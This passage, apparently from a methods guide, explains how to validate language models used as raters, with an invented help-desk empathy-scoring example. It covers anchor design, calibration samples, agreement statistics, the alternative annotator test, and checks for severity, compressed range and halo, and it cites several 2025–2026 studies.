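The near misses contain features that a model might mistake for empathy. The one for level 4, for example, is more emotional than many better replies. The prompt also needs a rule for replies that meet the customer's deadline without mentioning it. The company might decide that these replies still earn a 5.

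### Prompts with and without anchors

A fair test of anchors has a rater score the same items with and without the anchors, changing nothing else. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) used this design with human raters. One form had anchors, another had the same performance dimensions without anchors, and a third had dimensions the researchers had chosen in advance. Comparing the forms separates the effect of the anchors from the effect of choosing the dimensions carefully.

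Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, ran a similar test with four language models. They began with published scoring guides, some of which were vague. In the guide for story complexity, a level 2 story was "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". In the rewritten guide, the elements are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". Zhang and colleagues drew the new wording from reasoning that models had produced when their ratings matched human ratings.

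On three tasks, they also tested the effect of rewriting only the level descriptions, measuring agreement with human ratings by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two raters put a pair of items in the same order. Agreement rose from 0.303 to 0.380 for how engaging a story was, from 0.166 to 0.185 for the factual consistency of news summaries, and only from 0.354 to 0.359 for the correctness of chatbot answers. The new descriptions are more concrete than the old ones, but they still describe each level in general terms, without examples.

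Extra detail does not always make a model agree more with human raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifications written without human labels made models agree more with one another but not with human raters. For story engagement, the full revisions by Zhang and colleagues, which drew on human ratings, raised agreement with people but lowered agreement among the four models from 0.883 to 0.810. Choosing between the two guides by agreement among the models would have selected the one that agreed less with human raters.

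Scored examples made a larger difference in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), which concerns short admissions interviews but also tests its method on a public set of school essays. Removing the three scored examples from the prompt lowered agreement with human scores on one essay task from 0.663 to 0.503, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large disagreements most. Replacing the detailed scoring guide with a generic one also tended to lower agreement.

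Vera Pichardo's *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports an even larger gain, though not for a model prompted to return a score. The formal anchors for satisfaction included "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor." The plain-language version began "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time". With the plain anchors, the share of survey answers placed at exactly the right point rose from 9 of 17 to 14 of 17 (29 percentage points).

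The rater was an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can find the anchor most similar to an answer. Formal anchors share so much wording that the program could barely distinguish them. Their average similarity to one another was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the plain anchors. Vera Pichardo also used the same 17 answers to choose the program's settings. A single researcher assigned all the reference ratings and considered about 14 of the 69 in the larger test set open to dispute.

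On those 69 answers, the wording of the scale labels made little difference to how often language models that rated the text directly matched the reference rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it 87% of the time with both generic labels and labels written for the question. GPT-4o matched it 83% of the time with generic labels and 80% with question-specific ones. However, the comparison tested short labels rather than full behavioural anchors, and most of the answers were easy to place on the scale. Claude also missed different answers under the two prompts, even though its totals were equal.

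Anchors seem to help most when they add information from human ratings that the model lacked. They make little difference when the model and the raters already understand the scale the same way.

### Choices in the design of the prompt

#### The number of scale points

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This measure also falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other.

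The result supports short scales less strongly than it seems to. All raters could give fractions such as 3.5, so the study compared numerical ranges rather than how many categories each scale had. The ranking of the scales also changed with the task. The 0–10 scale did best on open-ended chatbot answers (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5), and 0–100 on judging whether two sentences mean the same. Each of those results is based on 25 items.

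*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that models agreed with people much better when they marked each criterion as met or not met than when they could also give partial credit. Agreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the categories, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of this gain is automatic, because merging two categories removes every disagreement between them. A two-point empathy scale would raise agreement in the same way, but it could no longer distinguish a stock apology from a reply that meets the customer's deadline. The scaling step is a better guide to the number of points. If the judges cannot tell incidents at level 3 from incidents at level 4, the company should merge those levels.

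#### Examples for each anchor

The best number of examples is not known. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites other 2026 work on essay scoring and instruction following, in which representative examples tended to help and more complex scoring guides hurt. One example and one near miss per level is therefore a reasonable start. The company should add more only if they improve agreement on replies that it did not use to choose them. Examples at the same level should also vary, because if every example at level 5 is long and mentions a deadline, the model may base its ratings on length and deadlines.

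#### One trait per call or all at once

When a model scores accuracy, clarity and empathy in one answer, the earlier scores are already in the text when it produces the later ones. Separate calls prevent this and may reduce halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had three language models judge the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs both ways and reached the same main conclusions. Those conclusions concern how language models compare with cheaper classifiers, so this is only an indirect test of halo. Separate calls cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. The work cited in *Agreement Without Alignment* found that they tended to help, so they are a sensible default for three traits.

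#### Quoted evidence before the score

The prompt can ask the model to quote the words that justify a score. The quotation has to come before the score, because a model writes its answer in order and a later quotation cannot influence a score already given. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the reply, and a supervisor can judge whether they name the customer's difficulty or could be said to any customer.

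The evidence that quoting improves the scores is indirect. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original level descriptions but rewrote the instructions as a step-by-step procedure, agreement on chatbot correctness rose from 0.354 to 0.374, a larger gain than the new level descriptions produced on the same task. But even a relevant quotation does not prove that the score depends on it.

### Revising anchors from disagreements with people

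Anchors usually need revision after the model has used them on real items. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations. It rated each remark from 1 to 5 on six scales, including urgency, clarity and encouragement. GPT-4o had also proposed the criteria and anchors after reading samples of the remarks.

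Two raters with surgical knowledge then scored 30 remarks without seeing the model's scores. When both raters gave a remark the same score and the model had given it a different one, the remark became a new example in the prompt, with at most two new examples per anchor. The rule is cautious because a single rater who disagrees with the model may be wrong, and a disputed remark would make a poor anchor.

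On a further 30 remarks, agreement between the model and the average of the two raters ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability (quadratic weighted kappa). Agreement between the two raters ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few remarks. For example, the interval for encouragement runs from 0.42 to 0.86.

Kocielnik and colleagues also used the model's own scores to choose the test remarks, taking two high-scoring remarks, one in the middle and two low-scoring ones for each scale. This guarantees a wide spread of scores, which tends to raise kappa above what a random sample would give. The revised prompt worked fairly well, but they did not report agreement before the revision, so the study does not show whether the new examples improved the prompt.

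The anchors did not make models interchangeable either. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next also used the finished scales, and their average agreement with GPT-4o was only 0.53 and 0.60.

The invented help desk drew its 200 shared replies at random, so it can use them to avoid most of these problems. It could use 50 to find new examples and score the other 150 with both the old and the new prompt. If agreement with the human raters is higher with the new prompt, the new examples have helped.

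### Signs that the model is not using the anchors

#### Scores piled on a few values

Language models often use a few scores heavily and the others rarely. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) describes work by Licht and colleagues (2025) that found this pattern, and also found that different models distribute their scores for the same texts differently. A model may also skip a level between the ends of the scale. In one of Vera Pichardo's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote survey answers to match given ratings and then rated them. Answers written to deserve a 2 received ratings 0.66 points too low on average. No rating was more than one point off, so at least 66% of these answers received a 1. The model may have written them too harshly, or it may have tended to avoid giving a 2.

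The check is to count how often the model gives each score and compare the counts with those of a single human rater on the same items. The average of two raters is less suitable, since averaging itself pulls scores towards the middle. For the 200 help-desk replies, the invented counts might be:

| Empathy score | Model | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |
| 3 | 70 | 76 |
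| 4 | 122 | 56 |
| 5 | 2 | 22 |

The model gives 96% of the replies a 3 or a 4, compared with 66% for the human rater. The model's scores are also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.57 compared with the rater's 1.01. The company should therefore check which anchor the model applied to the 38 replies that the rater gave a 2.

#### Avoided extremes

Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 text that about 10,000 baseball fans had written about a game and asked it to estimate the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given. The prompt contained no anchors. The estimates were 1.2 points too high for fans who gave 0 to 2, and 0.8 points too low for those who gave 9 or 10. Repeating the prompt would not have exposed the problem, since 87% of the estimates were identical in all three runs.

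Any imperfect estimate tends to be too high for the lowest ratings and too low for the highest, so this pattern alone does not prove that a model avoids the ends of the scale. Some fans also gave a 10 and then wrote about the parking, so their comments may not explain their ratings.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a starker case in essays by learners of English. Of the human ratings, 36.3% were at levels 4 and 5, while none of five automated judges gave more than 4.2% of its ratings at those levels. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up the labels that fell halfway between two levels, which were nearly half of the total. They suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, and propose testing this by adding example essays for each level.

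The help desk can use the incidents it set aside to test whether the model avoids the ends of the scale. The judges placed some of these incidents at 1 and 5, so a model that uses the whole scale should give them those scores. If it gives the best incidents a 4, it is avoiding the top of the scale. If it gives them a 5 but almost never gives a 5 to real replies, top-level replies may be rare, or the model may fail to recognise ones that differ from the examples.

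#### No change without the anchors

If a model uses the anchors, removing them should change its scores. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) had language models place political actors on 21-point scales, first with only the two ends of each scale named and then with full definitions. Across 376 pairs of scores, the average shift was 1.79 points and the two sets correlated at about 0.90, so the definitions changed many scores but left the order largely intact. One model moved the Israeli party Likud from +4 to −3 on liberal democracy after the definition made clear that holding elections was not enough.

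The help desk should have the model score the 200 replies twice with the full prompt and once without the anchors. The repeat run shows how many scores change by chance. If 3% of the scores change on the repeat and 4% change without the anchors, the anchors have almost no effect on the scores. If many more change without the anchors, the company still has to check that the anchors improve agreement with the human raters.

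#### No change when the anchors move

A model may also score the same without the anchors because it already rates empathy the way they describe. To check whether it uses the anchors, the company can swap the descriptions of levels 2 and 4 and leave the numbers in place. A model that applies the descriptions should now give a 2 to most of the replies that used to get a 4. If it still gives them a 4, it is relying on the usual meaning of the numbers, in which higher is better. Listing the levels in a different order is a different test, because each description keeps its number and the scores should stay the same.

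Some models may treat exchanged descriptions as a mistake and correct it without saying so. For a gentler test, the company could move one boundary by rewriting level 4 so that a general apology is enough. It could then check whether replies with such an apology rise from 3 to 4 while the other replies keep their scores. If they do not rise, longer anchors are unlikely to help. The company could instead have the model answer the four yes-or-no questions from the construct map, and use a fixed rule to turn the answers into a score.

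## Collecting the human ratings for the comparison

In the invented help-desk example, the calibration slice is the 200 randomly chosen replies that both the human raters and the model score. The company uses it to compare the model with the human raters and later to correct the model's scores, so a mistake in choosing the replies or collecting the ratings affects all the later results.

### Drawing the items

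In a random draw, every reply has the same chance of selection, so agreement in the slice is a fair estimate of agreement across all 1,000 replies. But a random draw includes few replies with rare scores. In the invented counts for empathy, the human rater gave a 1 to only 8 of the 200 replies, too few to show how well the model recognises dismissive replies.

The company could instead add more replies that are likely to be poor to the slice. It does not know the human scores in advance, so it might use the model's scores to choose them. Suppose the model gives a 1 or a 2 to 30 of the 1,000 replies. The company takes all 30, adds a random 170 of the other 970, and has a human rater score all 200. Each reply then needs a weight, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. The 30 each have a weight of 1, and the 170 each have a weight of 970/170, or about 5.7, because each one represents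 that many replies.

| Who gives the reply a 1 or a 2 | Replies in the slice | Estimate for all 1,000, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the human rater | 27 | 27 |
| Only the model | 3 | 3 |
| Only the human rater | 34 | 194 |
| Neither | 136 | 776 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Kappa is almost three times as high without the weights, because the slice contains every reply that the model scored low but less than a fifth of the poor replies that it missed. The weights remove this distortion but make the estimate less precise, since each of the 170 ratings counts nearly six times. Choosing replies by an outside sign of trouble, such as a customer complaint, might catch more of the poor replies that the model missed, but that design needs weights too.

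Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had GPT-4.1-mini read survey answers and mark those whose writers had already made up their minds about a policy issue. It marked only 10.3% of the answers, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 positive cases. They therefore drew 100 answers at random and chose another 100 by their labels from an earlier draft of the prompt (55 positive and 45 negative). They also reported agreement separately for the random half, which needs no weights. The table gives kappa with its 95% interval.

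| Raters compared | All 200 answers | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater A and human rater B | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) | 0.80 (0.56–0.96) |
| Model and rater A | 0.91 (0.83–0.96) | 0.71 (0.39–0.93) |
| Model and rater B | 0.80 (0.71–0.89) | 0.66 (0.39–0.86) |

The two people agree with each other about equally in both columns, but the model's agreement with them is 0.20 and 0.14 lower in the random half. This drop is consistent with Ashkinaze and colleagues' warning that choosing answers by a model's label can inflate the model's agreement. The intervals are too wide to confirm that this happened here, because each rater found only 9 to 13 positive answers in the random half.

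### Keeping development items out of the final check

Before this check, the same two raters used 60 other answers, which Ashkinaze and colleagues call "calibration responses", to train and to settle the coding rules. In each of three rounds, they coded 20 new answers independently, compared their labels, discussed every disagreement and revised the codebook. They then finalised the codebook and the prompt. None of the 60 answers were included in the final 200.

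Revising a rubric until people and the model agree on certain items partly fits the rubric to those items. A clarification that settles one odd reply may not help with the next, and if a reply is used as a scored example, the prompt contains its correct score. A help desk that uses 50 of its 200 replies to improve the anchors therefore has 150 left for the final check. If someone then studies the model's errors on those 150 and changes the prompt again, the company needs ratings of new replies.

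The survey study did not fully separate prompt writing from rating, because rater A also turned the codebook into the model's prompt. The model agreed somewhat more with rater A than with rater B. This difference may be due to chance, but it is safer to have different people write the prompt and supply the reference ratings.

### Training, blinding and overlap

The raters should practise using the anchors on replies outside the slice, and discuss those replies until they agree on what the rules mean. Even well-trained raters can have low reliability, as those in the Amazon study did.

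During the real scoring, the raters should not see the model's scores. A rater who knows that the model gave a 4 may lean towards a 4, and the comparison would then partly measure the model's agreement with itself. The company should also hide the agent's name and mix any enriched replies with the others, so that raters can't tell from a reply's position how it was chosen.

Each rater should score alone, and the company should save those scores before any discussion. Discussion can produce a better reference score for a disputed reply, but scores settled that way cannot be used to measure how well two people agree. At least some replies need scores from more than one person. At the help desk, both raters score all 200 replies. A larger team can divide the work if its members also score some of the same replies, as the annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus did.

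### The human ceiling

Two careful people who use the same anchors will still disagree on some replies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) notes that individual human raters also depart from the majority label, so even a person would not score perfectly against it. We can't tell whether a model's agreement is good without knowing how well people agree. The usual benchmark is the human ceiling, or how well one human rater predicts another on the same items.

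The benchmark has to match the comparison. Suppose that the two help-desk raters' empathy scores correlate 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters whose scores correlate r with one another:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 1.34 / 1.67 = 0.80. If the raters are equally good and their errors are independent, a third person's scores should correlate √(0.67 × 0.80) = 0.73 with that average. The model's scores in the earlier example correlated 0.60 with the average, and the fair comparison is with 0.73, because the 0.67 correlation between two single raters would be too low a standard.

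"Ceiling" is a loose term for this benchmark, because a score with no random error would correlate √0.80 = 0.89 with the average. A model that is more consistent than a person could therefore exceed 0.73 without anything being wrong.

### What a weak reference does to the comparison

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents that the employees wrote, giving up to 22 points for an action plan and up to 20 for a communications response. To check the model's grades, the researchers assigned 96 of the documents to eight trained raters working in four pairs. The raters did not know the model's scores or the writers' experimental group. Only 61 documents received both human ratings.

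The human raters agreed poorly with each other. Their weighted kappa was 0.21 overall, 0.28 for the action plans and 0.12 for the communications responses. Kappa between the model and the human raters was negative for both tasks, which seems to mean that they agreed less than expected by chance. Yet the model's total scores had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.58 with the human averages. The model also gave scores 4.9 points higher on average than the human raters did.

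With the usual weights, a difference in average score pulls kappa towards zero but not below it, as long as the two sets of scores are positively correlated. Generous scoring alone therefore does not explain the negative kappas. They may come from the way kappa was calculated, and they are poor evidence that the model ranked documents in reverse order.

The weak human reference ratings also make the rank correlations hard to interpret. Farach and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between human raters. If that is the reliability of one rater, the average of two has a reliability of 0.64, and even an error-free score would correlate only about 0.80 with that average. The model's correlation of 0.79 for the action plans would then be close to the limit. However, its scores also correlated with the length of the plans (0.65), so a preference for long documents shared with the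 human raters may have contributed. The correlation of 0.58 for the other task could be due to a poor model, poor human ratings or the 68% of the model's scores that were at the maximum.

The average gap of 4.9 points is more reliable, because random disagreements about single documents largely cancel out when averaged. Farach and colleagues blame much of the human disagreement on an ambiguous rubric. Clearer anchors or more raters per document would have made the check more informative.

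### How many items the slice needs

A correlation from a sample is uncertain even if the ratings are excellent. The statistician Ronald Fisher's z transformation gives an approximate interval. For a correlation r from n items,

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For example, a correlation of 0.58 between the model and the human average has a z of ½ × ln(1.58 / 0.42) = 0.662. With 200 replies, the standard error is 1 / √197 = 0.071, so the 95% interval for z is 0.662 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or 0.523 to 0.802. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.48 to 0.67.

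| Replies in the slice | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.58 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.48–0.67 |
| 150 | 0.46–0.68 |
| 30 | 0.28–0.78 |

With 30 replies, the company could not tell a weak rater from a good one. Setting aside 50 of the 200 replies for work on the anchors reduces precision only slightly by comparison. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. The formula for the interval assumes a random sample and roughly normal scores, so it is only a guide for ranks and five-point scales.

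Noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with the model's ratings. Collecting more replies narrows the interval around that correlation but does not correct for the noise. With a budget of 400 ratings, the company can have two people score the same 200 replies or four people score the same 100. If the two raters agree as poorly as those in the Gap experiment, using four may be better.

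#### Choosing the items actively

In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to get a better estimate from the same number of human ratings. The model under test and several other models first score every item, which costs little. A program then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the budget for human ratings allows. For each subset, it calculates how well the model under test agrees with the other models, and it picks the subset where this agreement is closest to that for the whole collection. People rate only that subset.

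Across 15 datasets and four agreement statistics, the method's average estimation error was 18.7% lower than that of random choice. This is equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer human ratings, so the help desk would need about 135 rated replies instead of 200. The method's average error was lower in 84% of comparisons. When the task was only deciding whether a model's reliability passed a set threshold, the method did better than random choice 65% of the time.

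The method uses model scores to find a subset that resembles the whole, so it doesn't overload the slice with one kind of item as the enriched design did. But it works only if subsets that misrepresent agreement among models also misrepresent agreement with people. Unell and colleagues also deliberately accept some bias in the estimate to reduce its total error. The help desk wants to use its slice for several traits and for correcting scores, so a random draw suits it better. The active method makes more sense when expert ratings are very expensive and the only goal is to estimate one model's reliability.

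### Items with more than one defensible score

Even careful raters can disagree. Suppose a customer has a tax return due tonight, the agent writes, "I know today matters," and raters are asked whether the reply names the customer's difficulty. The same rater could defend either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or when the definition of the property is vague.

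Most rating forms force a single choice, which hides whether a rater would also have accepted another answer. Suppose 40% of raters accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no", and 30% accept both and choose "yes" half the time. The form then records 55% "yes", although 70% of raters find "yes" acceptable. It would record the same 55% if 55% of raters accepted only "yes" and the rest accepted only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal what raters find acceptable only if the form specifies how to answer whenever a rater finds more than one answer reasonable, for example by choosing a "maybe" option.

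Their alternative is to collect a response set, meaning every answer that a rater considers reasonable. This matters because people and models may settle unclear cases differently. If a human rater and a model both accept "yes" and "no", but the human tends to choose "no" and the model "yes", they will seem to disagree about replies they view the same way.

In tests with 11 rating tasks and eight models, choosing a model by forced-choice agreement led to results up to 30% worse than choosing by response sets. The largest loss, which was not typical, came in a task on toxic comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice, but it was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small, which ranked first by response sets and seventh by forced choice. The rating form can therefore change which model a company picks.

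The help desk could let its raters mark "3 or 4" when both scores fit the anchors. The company should then report the average number of scores marked per reply, since a rater who accepts every score would agree with any model. It must also decide how to use replies that receive more than one score. For staff training, it might treat a "2 or 3" as a 2, so that a supervisor reads the reply. A decision about pay should not depend on such a reply.

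### The alternative annotator test

A correlation or a kappa does not say whether the company may use the model in place of a further human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or a no. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The help desk would have to find a third rater, because leaving out one of two would make a single person the whole reference. The steps are:

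1. Leave out one human rater, say Ana.
2. For each reply, measure how close the model's score is to the scores of the remaining raters, and how close Ana's score is to them.
3. Count the share of replies on which the model is at least as close as Ana, and the share on which Ana is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
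5. Repeat this for every human rater, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the share of human raters that the model beats, called the winning rate. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes.

Suppose that on 100 replies the model is at least as close as Ana on 78, and Ana is at least as close as the model on 70. The model is then strictly closer on 30 replies, Ana on 22, and they tie on 48. The difference in shares is 0.08 in the model's favour, with a standard error of 0.072. Without an allowance, the test statistic is 0.08 / 0.072 = 1.1, which is not significant, but an allowance of ε = 0.15 raises it to 0.23 / 0.072 = 3.2, which is significant. The model therefore beats Ana only because the company accepts a somewhat worse rater at a lower price, so anyone who reports a pass should also report and justify ε.

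On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt, but results varied by trait. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but had difficulty with shape. In ratings of emotional support for queer young people, all six models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine aspects. The help desk should therefore run the test separately for accuracy, clarity and empathy.

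The original test requires the same raters to score all the items, but the later version by Omar and colleagues does not. It repeatedly draws items, takes three human ratings of each and replaces one with the model's. The model passes only if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%, so finding no significant loss of agreement is not enough. In a newer set of models, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed with a standard prompt. Four failed even though agreement had not fallen, because the estimates were too uncertain. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, 95 passed, although choosing the best of several attempts makes it easier to pass.

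Passing is some evidence of accuracy. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the later test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But without known labels, neither version of the test can detect an error that the model shares with the human raters. If everyone at the help desk mistakes a stock apology for specific concern, a model that makes the same mistake will pass.

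The result also depends on who the raters are. A model can look good when compared with weak raters, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to always report how well the human raters agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a model that answered at random began to pass their test once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend using it only where agreement is at least 0.2. Models can also fail when human agreement is high, as every model did on a loneliness dataset where agreement was 0.90.

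A model can also pass against the full pool of raters but fail against some groups within it. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the full pool. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A help desk with customers in several countries could have the same problem if all its raters come from one country.

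## Comparing the model's scores with the human raters' scores

The alternative annotator test gives only a pass or a fail, so the help desk cannot use it to find out how its model's scores differ from the human raters' scores. The model might consistently score too high, keep its scores close to the middle of the scale, rank the replies differently, or base its scores for accuracy, clarity and empathy on one general impression. These faults need different remedies, and no single statistic detects them all.

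### What each statistic measures

Suppose that one human rater and two models score six replies for empathy:

| Reply | Human rater | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Model A scores every reply exactly one point higher than the human rater does, and Model B uses only 2 and 3. Several statistics can describe the difference:

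- Pearson correlation, the kind used for the help desk so far, stays the same if a rater adds a point to every score or doubles the gaps between scores.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the items. A single extreme score affects it less.
- The intraclass correlation for consistency is V_items / (V_items + V_residual), where V_items is the variance due to the items and V_residual is what remains unexplained.
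- The intraclass correlation for agreement adds V_raters, the variance between the raters' averages, to the bottom of that fraction.
- Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − D_observed / D_chance. D_observed is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same reply. D_chance is the average squared difference when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other.
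- The mean difference is the model's average score minus the human average.
- The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of a single human rater.

For Model A, V_items is 1.1, V_raters is 0.5 and V_residual is 0. Consistency is therefore 1.1 / 1.1 = 1, and agreement is 1.1 / 1.6 = 0.69. Its kappa is 1 − 1 / 2.83 = 0.65.

| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
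| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, agreement | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mean difference | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ratio of spreads | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Identical scores | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The two models have similar kappas but err in different ways. Subtracting one point from each of Model A's scores makes them all match the human rater's. No such rule can correct Model B's scores, because it gave a 3 both to replies that the human rater scored 3 and to the one scored 4. In large samples, quadratic weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation for agreement are almost equal, so reporting both adds little information, and much less than reporting the mean difference and the ratio of spreads.

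*CliniCIRCA* (2026) found a similar gap between correlation and agreement. A language model flagged errors in summaries of mental health records, and an annotator decided which flags to uphold. The numbers of flagged and upheld errors per summary had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 but an intraclass correlation for agreement of only 0.11. The model flagged 4.3 more errors per summary on average than the annotator upheld, and in one summary the annotator upheld only 5 of its 100 flags. *CliniCIRCA* concludes that the model can rank summaries but cannot measure their error rates. The Spearman correlation may overstate how well the model ranks summaries, because the annotator was reviewing the model's own flags.

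### A check for severity

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others on the same items, and the mean difference between two raters' scores measures it. In the invented counts for the 200 help-desk replies, the model's average for empathy is 3.60 and the human rater's is 3.23, so the model is more lenient than the human by 0.37 points. If the differences for single replies have a standard deviation of 0.84, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.84 / √200 = 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.49 points.

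The company should repeat this calculation for each kind of reply that it plans to compare. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had three small language models judge, from 1 to 5, how much of a sentence's meaning survived translation into another language and back. It compared the models' average scores with the average scores of three linguists on 300 sentence pairs. The correlation was 0.80 for languages with plenty of online text, 0.77 for a middle group and 0.78 for languages with little. The mean differences, in the same order, were −0.29, −0.35 and 0.00.

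Burkert and colleagues note that an offset does not change the ranking of translation systems if the same judges score them all. But the benchmark also compares languages, and the offset affects those comparisons. If the models underrate translations by 0.29 points for the first group and not at all for the last, they understate the gap between those groups by about 0.3 points. This estimate is rough because each group had only four languages and the sample over-represented poor translations.

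### A check for compression of range

A rater compresses the range when its scores vary less than other raters' scores. For the help-desk model, the ratio of its standard deviation to the human rater's is 0.57 / 1.01 = 0.56. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports a median ratio of 0.45 among 14 models that rated health advice in three Indian languages. For five models that rated answers to everyday questions, the average ratio was between 0.69 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

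Widening the spread of a model's scores does not necessarily make them more accurate. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained three models on human ratings, the average ratio rose from 0.32 to 1.07, but the correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

A narrow spread is not always a fault either. If a model's scores correlate r with a human rater's, the straight-line prediction of the human scores with the smallest squared error has a spread of r times the human spread. The help-desk model's correlation of 0.60 with the average of two raters corresponds to about 0.55 with one rater, close to the 0.56 ratio of its spread to the human spread. Stretching its scores to match the human spread would therefore increase its average error. The model is still a poor tool for finding dismissive replies, because it never gives a 1.

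To find where the compression occurs, the company should group the replies by the first human rater's scores and, in each group, calculate the mean difference between the model's scores and the second rater's. The second rater's errors are independent of the grouping, whereas using one rater for both steps would be misleading because that rater's errors would also affect which group a reply falls into.

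### A check for halo

Halo is a general impression that pulls a rater's scores on separate traits closer together. A high correlation between a model's accuracy and empathy scores does not prove halo, because good agents may write replies that are both accurate and kind. The company therefore checks whether the model's errors on the two traits are correlated. For each reply, it subtracts the second human rater's scores from the model's, separately for accuracy and empathy, and then correlates the two sets of differences. It repeats this with the first human rater's scores in place of the model's.

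Suppose the correlation is 0.45 for the language model and 0.20 for the first rater. The second rater's halo contributes to both correlations, so only the difference between them is evidence that the language model has more halo than the first rater. Researchers who use the many-facet Rasch model correlate the residuals instead, which are the parts of the scores that remain after accounting for the item, the rater and the difficulty of the trait.

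### An audit of 12 models as essay raters

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied all three checks to 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The models scored 2,377 essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards 0 to 1,000 points across five competencies. The other 1,400 were English school essays from ASAP, a public dataset in which two trained raters scored every essay.

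Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. However, the evidence for this timing comes from Sunkavalli's own records, since a copy of the plan went to a public repository only afterwards.

#### Severity and compression

On the ENEM essays, the average gap between model and human scores ranged from +30 points for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a span of 219 points. All 12 correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Five of the models illustrate the pattern:

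| Model | Mean difference (points) | Pearson correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

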